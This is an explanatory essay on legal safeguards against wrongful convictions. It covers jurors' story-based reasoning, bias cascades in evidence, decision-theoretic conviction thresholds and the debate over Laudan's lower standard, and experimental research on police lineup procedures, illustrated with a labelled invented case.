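# Legal safeguards against convictions built on a persuasive but false story

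## How a persuasive case can convict an innocent person, and where safeguards act

A wrongful conviction is the conviction of a person who did not commit the crime, including cases in which no crime took place. The first known examples in the United States date from 1819, when a Vermont court sentenced the brothers Stephen and Jesse Boorn to death for killing their sister's husband. Both had confessed under interrogation. Stephen was waiting to hang when the supposed victim turned up alive in another state. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) recount the case in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of false confessions. They also report that the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of convicted people whom officials later cleared on new evidence of innocence, lists more than 3,600 cases from 1989 to 2024. Wrongful convictions also harm other people when the real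 offender stays free. In one set of cases, DNA had cleared the prisoner and identified the real offender. Of 109 such offenders who had escaped arrest, 102 committed further crimes, including 43 homicides.

Legal systems have safeguards against wrongful convictions. Some control how police run a lineup or an interrogation, some limit the evidence on which a court may convict, and some allow closed cases to be reopened. Many of these safeguards can also protect guilty defendants. The opposite error is a wrongful acquittal, in which a person who committed the crime goes free, either by verdict or because prosecutors drop the case.

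Simon (2011) points out in *The Limited Diagnosticity of Criminal Trials* that in most cases police solve, the perpetrator's identity was never in doubt. But in contested cases that rest on human testimony, Simon argues that trials separate the guilty from the innocent much less well than courts assume.

### How jurors turn evidence into a verdict

Trial evidence is hard to follow. Witnesses testify out of chronological order, some important events had no witnesses, and jurors may hear the two sides' versions of the same moment at widely separated points in the trial. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors cope by building a story. The Open University's *Jury decision making* describes their "story model" as the most popular theory of jury decisions.

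Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe three stages in a juror's decision. First, the juror arranges the testimony into a story in which events lead people to form goals and act on them, with consequences, and fills the gaps with general knowledge of how people behave. Next, the juror learns from the judge's instructions which verdicts are possible and which elements each requires, such as identity and state of mind. Finally, the juror looks for the verdict that best fits the story. The standard of proof applies at this stage. If the story does not establish every required element beyond reasonable doubt, the juror will probably acquit.

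In this model, a story is coherent if it has all the parts a story should have, its parts do not contradict one another, and it resembles things the juror knows to happen. A juror's confidence in a story depends on its coherence, how much of the credible testimony it covers, and whether the juror has a rival story in mind. Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the inferences drawn from them.

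The model has experimental support, mostly from studies of mock jurors, who judge a simulated trial. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) found that people from jury pools who reached different verdicts had built different stories. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a later test that varied the order of the evidence. Mock jurors convicted most often when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's evidence followed the order in which witnesses had appeared at the original trial. They convicted least often when these orders were swapped. Reordering evidence does not change whether the defendant is guilty, so this is fairly direct evidence that how easily evidence forms a story affects verdicts by itself. However, a few mock jurors did not reason by building a story, and Pennington and Hastie had not studied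 extremely violent or racially charged cases.

### Why a coherent story can be false

An account is coherent when its parts fit together well, but it can still be false, and jurors cannot check it directly against what happened. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* applied ECHO, a computer program that scores how well hypotheses and evidence fit together, to stories that Pennington and Hastie's subjects had built from one trial. ECHO reached the same verdicts as the subjects. Although the testimony was inconsistent, it raised the coherence of two stories that led to very different verdicts and could not both be right.

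A story can seem to fit the evidence partly because of how the juror reads that evidence. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argued that the facts push a juror towards a conclusion while the emerging conclusion changes how the juror interprets the facts. Evidence for the favoured verdict then seems stronger and evidence against it weaker, until the case seems clearer than it was. Warnings do not reliably prevent this. In experiments reviewed in *Diverging Decisions?*, mock jurors interpreted new evidence in favour of the verdict they already preferred, even after being instructed not to. Some people are more prone to such certainty than others. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* found that jurors who built a single story and ignored the evidence against it chose more extreme verdicts and felt very sure of them.

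A more serious problem is that pieces of evidence can influence one another before any juror hears the case. Three pieces of evidence that agree should persuade more than one does, provided that they are independent, meaning that their errors do not come from the same source. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) illustrates this with the "Swiss cheese model" from accident investigation. Each check in a system is a slice of cheese, and an error gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. That should be rare, but it becomes more likely when police, forensic examiners and prosecutors talk to one another. Dror calls it a "bias cascade" when one piece of biasing information reaches several of them, and a "bias snowball" when each person influenced passes a further biased result to the next. The court then counts an eyewitness's account twice, once as testimony and once through the opinion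 of an expert who knew what the eyewitness had said.

### An invented case

Suppose a man stabs a shopkeeper during a robbery one winter evening, and a woman across the road sees him run off. Police suspect Hallam, a local man who has an old conviction for theft but had nothing to do with the robbery.

The witness views a lineup of Hallam and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The detective beside her knows which man is the suspect. When she wavers between two faces, the detective suggests another look at number four, who is Hallam. She picks him, and by the trial she is certain of her choice.

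Detectives now have a culprit and stop looking for another. The Morin Inquiry, which examined a Canadian wrongful conviction, called this tunnel vision and defined it as "a single-minded and overly narrow focus on a particular investigative or prosecutorial theory" (quoted in Innocence Canada's *Tunnel Vision*). It does not require bad faith. Findley and Scott's *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* traces it to ordinary human bias, the pressures of an adversarial system, and rules and training that teach it.

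The detectives question Hallam for nine hours and record only the last twenty minutes. They tell him that a witness has identified him, and they ask about the knife in the canal and the till drawer on the floor. He gives in, and his confession mentions the knife and the drawer, which the newspapers never reported. False confessions usually contain details like these, though to a jury they look like proof of guilty knowledge. Kassin and colleagues cite a study by the legal scholar Brandon Garrett of 66 false confessions, 62 of which contained accurate details that were not public. Police can pass on such details without meaning to, through leading questions or photographs of the scene. Simon notes that in 27 of an earlier set of 38 cases, detectives testified that they had disclosed nothing.

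Hallam's sister had said he was at her flat that evening, but after hearing of the confession, she is no longer sure which evening it was. In an experiment with a staged theft, 95% of participants who had been in the same room as the accused person still said so after hearing that she denied the theft, but only 45% did after hearing that she had admitted it.

A fingerprint examiner who knows that Hallam has confessed then compares his print with a smudged one from the drawer and reports a match. A second examiner reads the first one's report and agrees. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The study had only five examiners, so the percentage is rough. Meanwhile, a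 taxi driver has phoned the police to describe a different man, and nobody tells the defence.

At trial the prosecution's story is complete and consistent, and it covers everything the jury hears. Hallam says that he was with his sister and that the police fed him the details in his confession. This defence may hurt him, because in work that Hastie reports, mock jurors convicted more often after a weak defence story than after none. The jury convicts Hallam on a witness, a confession and a fingerprint that all stem from a nudge at a lineup. His appeal fails because appeal judges hesitate to overrule jurors who watched the witnesses. Years later a laboratory tests the knife handle and finds another man's DNA.

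### Where each safeguard would act

| Point in Hallam's case | Safeguard | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lineup | Blind procedure: the officer in charge does not know which member is the suspect | Prevention |
| Interrogation | Recording from the first question to the last | Detection, with some prevention |
| First fingerprint examination | Linear sequential unmasking: the examiner records an analysis of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print or other case information | Prevention |
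| Second fingerprint examination | Blind verification: the second examiner does not know the first result | Detection |
| Before trial | Disclosure: the prosecution must hand over evidence that helps the accused, here the taxi driver's call | Detection |
| Trial | A judge's warning about eyewitnesses, or exclusion of the confession | Detection |
| Trial | Corroboration rule: no conviction on a single source | None here, because the confession and the print both count as support |
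| After a failed appeal | DNA testing, then referral by a review body or action by a conviction integrity unit | Detection, then correction by a court |

The safeguards fall into three groups. Blind lineups, recordings and the laboratory rules protect evidence while police and examiners are producing it. Corroboration rules, exclusion and judges' warnings govern what a court may convict on, and disclosure belongs in this group because it affects what evidence the court can consider. Appeals, review bodies and conviction integrity units (teams in American prosecutors' offices that re-examine their own office's convictions) reopen finished cases.

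Unlike safeguards that work only at trial, those in the first group can also protect defendants who plead guilty. Kassin and colleagues estimate that about 97% of American convictions come from guilty pleas. Some innocent people plead guilty too. Of the first 3,618 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations, 879 involved a guilty plea. Hallam's lawyer, faced with that confession, might well have advised him to take a deal. A properly run lineup would have helped him whether he took a deal or went to trial.

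Safeguards can prevent an error, detect it or correct it. Prevention keeps the error out of the evidence. Detection finds an error already there, which requires some record of how the evidence came about. Simon criticises trials largely because jurors lack this record. They hear testimony months or years after the event, when the investigation has already shaped it, and seldom see the original version. A full recording of Hallam's interrogation would let jurors hear who first mentioned the knife. Detection can still fail to protect a defendant if people do not act on what they find. In an experiment described by Kassin and colleagues, most of the 132 experienced judges recognised that a confession obtained under high pressure was coerced, yet the judges convicted more often when it was in the case.

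Discovering an error does not automatically lead to correction, in which a court or another authority undoes the conviction. Joseph Buffey confessed and pleaded guilty in West Virginia to sexual assault and robbery while the prosecutor held DNA results that excluded him. The state's supreme court let him withdraw the plea in 2015, and the DNA identified another man. The prosecutor still vowed to retry Buffey, who accepted a deal that freed him for time served but left him officially guilty. Review bodies can also be slow to act, as in the English case of Andrew Malkinson.

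A corroboration rule does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. It neither improves a piece of evidence nor finds the flaw in it. If the testimony of the woman across the road had been the only evidence against Hallam, the rule would have prevented his conviction, but it would also have freed a guilty man seen by only one truthful witness. The rule protects well only if the second source is independent of the first, and a rule that only counts sources does not check that. Some courts do check for independence. In April 2024 an Oregon circuit court, in a ruling that Dror quotes, barred prosecutors from telling jurors that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew what the first had concluded.

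### What each kind of evidence can show

Testing a safeguard requires knowing who was guilty, and usually nobody does. Mistakes in aviation and medicine can be visible because, as Dror remarks, aircraft crash and patients die, but a wrongful conviction looks the same as a correct one.

In experiments, the researcher stages the crime and so knows who committed it. Experiments can measure how often a procedure catches the culprit and how often it catches someone else, and they can change one thing at a time. They are less realistic, however, and critics have complained since at least the 1980s that results from a simulation with no real defendant may not carry over to court. Simon replies that a finding deserves trust when different laboratories, populations and methods converge on it. This is reasonable, but it leaves single studies with small samples weak. Field trials compare procedures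 on real witnesses in real investigations. Researchers there can't be certain who is guilty, but they do know that a witness who picks a filler has made a mistake.

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much a second piece of evidence adds if it is independent of the first. Their numerical inputs have to come from other sources. Case law establishes what a rule requires and how judges apply it, but it seldom shows whether the rule catches errors. Comparisons between countries cover whole systems in operation, but countries differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference in outcomes to any one rule.

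Exoneration files record real errors in detail, but only errors that were discovered. They leave out innocent people whom prosecutors released before trial, most of those who accepted a short sentence, and those still in prison whom nobody believes. How a database's cases are collected also affects its figures. False confessions contributed to nearly 30% of American DNA exonerations, counting confessions by co-defendants, while 13% of the people in the broader National Registry had themselves confessed. In a new European registry of 136 cases, the figure is 37%. None of these figures is the share of all wrongful convictions that involve false confessions, which Kassin and colleagues regard as unknowable.

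Case reviews have a similar limit. Each one reconstructs how a known wrongful conviction happened, so it cannot show how often the same conditions led to a correct verdict. Audits of review bodies can reveal somewhat more, because an auditor can reopen applications that the body rejected and find errors that never led to exonerations.

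## Models of the trade between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

A court that requires stronger evidence to convict will convict fewer innocent people but let more guilty people go. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can show how strong the evidence should be once someone has judged how bad each kind of error is, and most of the argument is about that judgment. But the same mathematics shows that some safeguards can spare innocent people without freeing guilty ones.

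### The conviction threshold

Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, given all the evidence. Let C be the cost of a wrongful conviction and A the cost of a wrongful acquittal. Convicting is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C. Acquitting is a mistake only if the defendant is guilty, so its expected cost is P × A. The court should convict when acquitting has the higher expected cost:

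P × A > (1 − P) × C, which rearranges to P > C / (C + A).

The law professor John Kaplan published this rule in 1968. The threshold depends only on how much worse one error is than the other. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, roughly the standard in American civil trials. If a wrongful conviction is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The ratio of ten comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, derives the same threshold and notes that lawyers customarily take "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean at least 90% certainty.

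Others have chosen very different numbers. The medieval philosopher Maimonides preferred acquitting a thousand guilty people to executing one innocent, which implies a threshold of 99.9%. Bismarck reportedly held that ten innocent people should suffer rather than one guilty person escape, which implies 9%. In *n Guilty Men*, Volokh (1997) quotes a basketball coach who favoured four to one. In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, Epps (2015) argues that Blackstone's principle became prominent because death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history does not justify it today.

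The number of wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals depends partly on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. Treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal therefore need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

Jurors also do not compute probabilities. Walen concedes that they cannot tell 90% from 95%, but thinks they can distinguish near certainty from very strong, moderate and evenly balanced evidence. Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, objects that jurors compare stories, so they may convict a defendant who is only 70% or 80% likely to be guilty if the prosecution's story is much better than the defence's. This is a good reason to doubt that the formula describes how jurors decide, but it can still be used to compare rules.

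### Raising the threshold or improving the evidence

Suppose 1,000 people stand trial, 900 of them guilty and 100 innocent. One item of evidence, such as an identification, points to 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. A court that convicts on this item alone convicts 720 guilty people and 10 innocent ones.

Now suppose the court requires a second item of the same quality and convicts only if both point to the defendant. Assume the items are independent, meaning that among the guilty, and separately among the innocent, the result of one item doesn't help predict the result of the other. Both items then point to 64% of the guilty (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of the innocent (0.1 × 0.1), so the court convicts 576 guilty people and 1 innocent one.

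Real items of evidence are often not independent. If p is the chance that one item points to a person and r is the correlation between the two items, the chance that both point to that person is p² + r × p × (1 − p). If each item points to 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, and the correlation is 0.5, both items point to 72% of the guilty and 5.5% of the innocent. If the second item only repeats the first, as when Hallam's second fingerprint examiner had read the first one's report, the correlation is 1 and the second item adds no protection.

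| What the court requires | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 720 | 10 | 280 |
| Two independent items | 576 | 1 | 334 |
| Two items with a correlation of 0.5 | 648 | 5.5 | 307 |
| Two items, the second an echo | 720 | 10 | 280 |
| One improved item, pointing to 5% of the innocent | 720 | 5 | 230 |

The last column counts each wrongful acquittal as 1 and each wrongful conviction as 10. On that scale, requiring two independent items does worse than requiring one, because it frees 16 guilty people for each innocent person it spares. Correlation between the items shrinks both numbers but leaves their ratio unchanged. The result depends on the invented percentages. If each item pointed to 30% of the innocent, requiring two independent items would free only about 7 guilty people per innocent person spared, and would do better than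 requiring one.

A rule that demands more of the same evidence raises the threshold for conviction, so it always frees some guilty people unless it has no effect. The last row instead improves an item of evidence. If a blind lineup halves the rate at which witnesses pick innocent suspects without changing the rate for guilty ones, five fewer innocent people are convicted and no additional guilty people go free. Real reforms may also reduce identifications of guilty suspects, so lineup researchers use ROC curves to check whether a new procedure helps witnesses tell the guilty from the innocent or only makes them more cautious. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) draws the same distinction for whole legal systems. Roughly, accuracy determines the overall error rate, and the burden of proof determines how the errors are divided between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

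A higher threshold is also a poor defence against evidence that only seems independent. In the example, the odds of guilt start at nine to one, and each item of evidence multiplies them by eight. Jurors who treat three such items as independent will put the odds at 4,608 to one, a 99.98% probability of guilt. If all three items stem from one nudge at a lineup, the odds should be only 72 to one, or 98.6%. A court that required 99% certainty would still convict, because the jurors would have counted the same evidence three times.

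### Laudan's case for a lower threshold

The philosopher Larry Laudan accepted the formula but argued that courts misjudge the harms it weighs. He claimed that safeguards for defendants create more victims than they save, because guilty people who go free commit more crimes. Laudan counts dropped cases as "acquittals", and they make up most of his total. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent, the Frequency of False Acquittals* (2015), he reports that 232,000 people arrested for violent crimes in the United States in 2008 escaped conviction, only 6% of them through a trial.

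Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, assumes that a guilty repeat offender who goes free commits at least 1.2 serious crimes in the roughly three years they would have spent in prison. A wrongful conviction therefore counts as 2.2 harms, one to the innocent prisoner and 1.2 to the victims of the real offender, who is still free. Laudan estimates that 3% of convictions for violent crime are wrongful. For 2008, that gives about 10,900 wrongful convictions with 24,000 victims, compared with 80,000 wrongful acquittals with 96,000 victims.

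With these values, the threshold for repeat offenders is 2.2 / (2.2 + 1.2), or 65%. Laudan assumes first-time offenders reoffend at a third of the rate, which lowers the harm of wrongly acquitting them to 0.4 and raises their threshold to 85%. The difference in reoffending has some support in figures from the United States Sentencing Commission, which show that 6.8% of federal offenders with no earlier arrests reoffended, compared with 36% of those with five or more. Laudan therefore proposed keeping proof beyond a reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and using the weaker "clear and convincing evidence" standard for repeat offenders. *The standard of proof and crime prevention* (Malarino, 2024) likewise argues that the traditional view neglects how acquitting guilty people weakens crime prevention, and it also considers the effects on deterrence and public confidence.

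Laudan also estimated the harm a stricter standard would cause. Walen (2017) sets out the calculation in a review of Laudan's book *The Law's Flaws*. If 3% of convictions are wrongful, about 32 guilty people are convicted for every innocent one. Laudan supposed that a slightly stricter standard would raise this ratio to 40 to one, and concluded that sparing 1,000 innocent people would free 40,000 guilty ones, who would then create 48,000 victims.

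This overstates the harm from a stricter standard. Releasing 40 guilty people for each innocent one would lower the ratio of guilty to innocent among those still convicted, which the stricter standard was meant to raise. A stricter standard releases the people with the weakest cases against them. If the threshold is now 91%, that group contains about ten guilty people for each innocent one, so sparing 1,000 innocent people would mean closer to 10,000 guilty people freed and 12,000 victims. By the same weights, sparing those innocent people prevents only about 2,200 harms, so Laudan's conclusion still holds, though the imbalance is much smaller.

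### Replies to Laudan

Critics of a lower standard often point out that a wrongful conviction can leave the real offender free. Laudan's calculation already includes this effect, and without it the threshold for repeat offenders would fall substantially, to 45%. But Walen notes that in some trials, such as those where the defendant pleads self-defence, everyone agrees on who did the act and disputes only whether it was a crime. A wrongful conviction in such a trial leaves no other offender at large.

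Laudan's 2018 estimate of the harm to the innocent prisoner, as equal to one violent crime, is more questionable. In a 2011 essay, which Walen examines, Laudan had estimated that a wrongful acquittal enables seven violent crimes and had treated the prisoner's harm as equal to all seven, giving a threshold of 14/21, or 67%. By 2018 Laudan had lowered the number of enabled crimes to 1.2, a count of known serious felonies, but had also lowered the prisoner's harm to one crime, so the threshold barely changed. If the prisoner's harm had stayed at seven crimes, the 2018 threshold would have been 87%.

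Walen also adjusts the 2011 estimate because other criminals may commit some of the crimes that an imprisoned offender would have committed, more recent studies mostly find that prison prevents fewer crimes, and prisoners, including innocent ones, suffer assaults. These adjustments bring the threshold to about 75%, and tripling the harm assigned to a wrongful conviction brings it to 90%. The formula can therefore support either Laudan's standard or the existing one, depending on values that cannot be derived from crime statistics.

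A different reply holds that the state is more responsible for harm it inflicts than for harm it fails to prevent. Findley quotes the nineteenth-century reformer Samuel Romilly, who said that when the guilty escape, the law "has merely failed", but when it punishes the innocent, it "creates the very evil it was to cure". Cassell (2018), in *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, warns that unlimited protections for the innocent can interfere with convicting the guilty. According to Findley, Cassell also argues that protecting people from crime is a special responsibility of modern government. Findley answers that a government, like a doctor, must first avoid doing harm. Neither argument produces a number. If, as Walen thinks, causing harm is only slightly worse than allowing it, this reply would raise C a little but would not justify a ten-to-one ratio.

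Walen's own objection is that some benefits should not enter the formula. Walen holds the retributive view that punishment must be deserved. On this view, the state may consider how many crimes a prison term would prevent only after it has established that the defendant deserves punishment. Otherwise it could convict someone who is probably innocent because locking that person up would be useful. Walen would therefore set the standard of proof by weighing the value of giving guilty people what they deserve against the wrong done to innocent ones, and judges that this calls for a high standard, though not the highest possible. People who value punishment mainly for preventing crime will not accept the retributive premise.

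Findley's most damaging criticism is of the error rates. Exonerations reveal some wrongful convictions, but almost nothing similar reveals wrongful acquittals, partly because American law bars retrying someone who has been acquitted. For acquittals at trial, Laudan relied on a 1960s study in which judges rated most of the cases that ended in acquittal as close. He inferred that the defendants in close cases were probably guilty. But judges had also considered the evidence strong in many cases that later ended in exoneration. Laudan also gave inconsistent figures for trial acquittals for violent crime in 2008, with 15,000 in the 2015 piece and 1,500 in the 2018 table.

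Dropped cases are also hard to classify. Laudan counts many of the defendants as guilty people freed by the high standard of proof, but Findley replies that prosecutors with weak evidence often offer a plea bargain instead of dropping the charge. If a defendant has an 80% chance of being convicted at trial and sentenced to 20 years, both sides may see a 16-year plea deal as reasonable. A high standard of proof may then shorten sentences more often than it frees people, and some of those who accept a deal will be innocent.

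Setting the standard by a defendant's record, as Laudan proposes, could also count that record twice against an innocent person. Police may suspect someone partly because of earlier convictions, as they might have suspected Hallam, and a long record would then also reduce the evidence needed to convict.

These replies leave Laudan's estimate of 65% with little support. The more modest claim, that raising the threshold also creates victims, is much harder to dismiss. But it applies only to safeguards that free guilty people. Findley instead proposes improving investigations and evidence to make both kinds of error rarer.

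### How the burden of proof changes behaviour

The threshold formula is a rule for deciding each case, and it takes the set of defendants as given. Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, argues that the burden of proof also affects who ends up in court. People deciding whether to commit a crime consider the chance of punishment, an effect Kaplow calls deterrence. People doing harmless things may stop if they fear a mistaken conviction, which he calls chilling. A lower burden of proof increases both deterrence and chilling.

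In Kaplow's analysis, the best evidence threshold depends on how much changing it would alter the chance of punishment for harmful and for harmless acts, how many people would behave differently as a result, and how much society would gain or lose. None of these can be worked out from the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Courts should require very strong evidence when the harmful act does little damage, is hard to deter, and resembles many useful activities. Weaker evidence should be enough if the act is disastrous and easy to deter, and few harmless acts look like it.

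A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful convictions. It protects each innocent defendant better but weakens deterrence. More crimes lead to more investigations, and each investigation may identify the wrong person. Suppose a stricter standard cuts an innocent suspect's risk of conviction by 10%, but the number of innocent suspects rises by 20%. Wrongful convictions would then increase by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Kaplow shows that this is possible but does not measure how often it happens, and says that the evidence needed to set real thresholds is not readily available.

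Wrongful convictions can also weaken deterrence, because they make obeying the law less worthwhile. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain that in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, they weaken it as much as wrongful acquittals, which make crime less risky. Deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of punishment for the guilty and for the innocent. In the worked example, if a person would face trial whether guilty or innocent, that gap is 70 percentage points with one item of evidence (80% against 10%). Requiring two independent items reduces it to 63 points, while the improved single item widens it to 75. In practice a guilty person is far more likely to face trial than an innocent one, so wrongful acquittals probably weaken deterrence more than these figures suggest.

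## Laboratory and field experiments on police lineups

A lineup is a memory test that police use to check a suspicion they already have. They show a witness the suspect among several similar-looking fillers and ask whether the witness recognises the culprit. According to *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018), American police do this hundreds of thousands of times a year, now almost always with photographs. Psychologists now agree on most of the rules for running a fair lineup, but they have long disputed whether witnesses should see the faces together or one at a time.

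### What the fillers do

A witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or pick nobody. Picking a filler is a mistake, but it convicts no one.

Fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent, protect the suspect against guesswork. Suppose a witness remembers almost nothing but assumes that the police have caught the right man. If an officer presents the suspect alone, a procedure called a showup, this witness will probably identify him. If the suspect appears with five fillers, a guess will pick him only one time in six. The other five times, the witness will pick a filler, and the police will learn that the witness is unreliable.

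The protection disappears if the suspect stands out, for example as the only bearded man when the witness described a beard. PsyPost reports that experiments at the University of Warwick suggest such lineups make witnesses more willing to pick the suspect and may also make them worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Fillers can also be too similar to the suspect. *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a witness with a good memory may struggle to find the culprit among near-doubles. In *Eyewitness Identification* (2017), a memo with guidance for American federal agencies, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates asks for at least five fillers who fit the witness's description but are not so similar to the suspect that someone who knew him would have trouble finding him.

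An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can undo all of this, even unintentionally. Yates gives the examples of telling the witness beforehand that police have arrested someone, praising the choice afterwards, and conveying either message by a gesture. Hallam's witness was also considering another face when the detective nudged her towards number four. If that face belonged to a filler, she might have picked it without the nudge and shown that her memory was poor. Instead, the prosecution used her identification as evidence.

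### Blind lineups, warnings and recorded confidence

A blind lineup, run by an officer who does not know who the suspect is, prevents such steering, but in a small police station every officer may know. Yates therefore also allows a "blinded" lineup, in which the officer may know who the suspect is but cannot see which photograph the witness is looking at. The officer can put each photograph in its own folder, shuffle the folders and stand where the photographs are not visible, or show the photographs on a screen that only the witness can see.

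Before the lineup, the officer should also warn the witness that the culprit may or may not be in it. Without this warning, witnesses tend to assume the culprit is there and that their task is to find him. Most tests of the warning took place in calm laboratories, but PsyPost describes a study in which biased instructions also skewed identifications after a simulated hostage-taking.

*Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, 2012) cites a review by the psychologist Steven Clark of four reforms: blind administration, the warning, fillers who match the description, and showing faces one at a time. All four reduced how often witnesses picked innocent suspects, but they also tended to reduce how often witnesses picked guilty ones.

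Losing correct identifications is a smaller drawback of blind administration than it seems. If a witness identifies the culprit because of a detective's hint, the court learns only that the detective suspected him, which it already knew. Without that identification, the prosecution may fail to get a conviction, but the conviction would have rested on less evidence than the jury believed.

Police can also record how sure the witness is before anyone reacts to the choice, since other people can easily inflate a witness's confidence. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him, and 352 of them picked an innocent man. Some were then told, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." Compared with people who were told nothing, they later remembered having been more certain when they chose and having had a better view of the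 gunman.

Psychologists once thought that even a witness's immediate confidence was nearly worthless as evidence of accuracy. A 1984 review found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two. Mickes and colleagues argue that correlation was the wrong statistic, because it can be very low even when confident witnesses are much more accurate than hesitant ones.

Newer work compares accuracy at each level of confidence. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which 6,230 people watched a mock crime at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Assuming half the suspects are guilty, high-confidence identifications were about 97% accurate. Witnesses also seemed to take a poor view into account when judging their confidence. At 10 feet, 33% made a high-confidence identification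 of a suspect. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, and 89% of their identifications were still correct.

The 97% figure does not hold in every experiment, so a prosecutor could not quote it in every case. In another experiment that Wixted and Mickes discuss, 1,194 witnesses saw the culprit from 20 metres. Only 19 of them confidently identified a suspect, and 63% of those identifications were correct. That group is very small, but *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, an experiment with children and adults published in December 2025, found that high confidence did not predict accuracy.

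Low initial confidence is probably the more useful warning. Many witnesses in DNA exoneration cases were certain at trial, but Wixted and Mickes note that it is hard to find cases in which the witness was equally certain when first tested. The woman who identified Hallam fits this pattern, and a record of her first words would have shown the jury that she hesitated.

### Showing the faces one at a time

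In the traditional, simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the faces together. Wells argued that this invites relative judgement, in which the witness compares the faces and picks the one that looks most like the culprit. Because one face always looks most like the culprit, the witness can pick someone this way even when the culprit is absent.

Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed the sequential lineup in 1985 to reduce false identifications. The witness sees one face at a time and must say yes or no before seeing the next. In most laboratory versions, the procedure stops at the first yes. In their experiment, the false identification rate was 43% with simultaneous lineups and 17% with sequential ones. Witnesses shown sequential lineups identified the culprit 50% of the time, not significantly less often than those shown simultaneous ones.

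By 2011, Nancy Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells had combined more than 70 laboratory comparisons in a meta-analysis. The averages below come from the studies with the most complete designs.

| Format | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 52% | 28% | 1.86 |
| Sequential | 44% | 15% | 2.93 |

The diagnosticity ratio is the rate at which witnesses identify guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they identify innocent ones. Sequential lineups reduced correct identifications by 15% and false ones by 46%, which raised the ratio, so Steblay and colleagues judged them superior.

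Whether that trade is worth making depends on what share of suspects are guilty. With 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, the sequential format prevents 13 mistaken identifications but also 8 correct ones. With 900 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, as in the earlier worked example, it still prevents 13 mistaken identifications but also 72 correct ones. If every identification led to a conviction, someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would accept even the second trade, but someone who thinks it is five times as bad would not.

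The 28% figure is also suspiciously high. In a fair lineup of six, witnesses are no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any filler, so even if every witness picked someone, only about 17% would pick the suspect. The innocent suspects in many of these experiments must therefore have resembled the culprit more than the fillers did. That can happen in real cases, but it makes the averages a poor guide to well-constructed lineups.

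Police forces acted on this research. By 2013, 30% of American law enforcement agencies had adopted the sequential format, at least as an option, according to a survey that Wixted and Mickes (2018) cite.

### Why a higher ratio can mislead

Mickes and colleagues argued in 2012 that the field had been using the wrong measure, the diagnosticity ratio. The ratio correctly describes how much a single identification should change a court's belief in guilt, because multiplying the odds of guilt before the identification by the ratio gives the odds after it. But a procedure can raise its ratio just by making witnesses more cautious, without helping them tell the guilty from the innocent.

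In an experiment by Neil Brewer and Wells, witnesses to a staged theft viewed simultaneous lineups and rated their confidence. Across all their choices, they identified 37% of guilty suspects and about 4% of innocent ones, a ratio of 9. The choices they made with at least 90% confidence had a ratio of 43 but identified only 9% of guilty suspects. A police chief who wanted only the highest ratio would therefore discard three-quarters of the correct identifications.

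Here is an invented comparison of two procedures, A and B.

| Procedure | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all choices | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| B, all choices | 45% | 5% | 9 |
| A, high-confidence choices only | 50% | 5% | 10 |

B looks better when the ratios are calculated from all choices. But if police count only the confident choices from A, it matches B's 5% rate of false identifications and identifies five more of every hundred guilty suspects, so A is the better procedure. If the last row had been 40% and 5%, B would have been better, yet the first two rows would have been the same. One pair of rates from each procedure is therefore not enough to show which is better.

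An ROC curve plots the rate at which witnesses identify guilty suspects against the rate at which they identify innocent ones. The researcher first counts only the most confident identifications, then adds the less confident ones step by step, plotting a new point each time. The procedure with the higher curve identifies more guilty suspects at any given rate of false identifications. Medical researchers have compared diagnostic tests this way since the 1970s.

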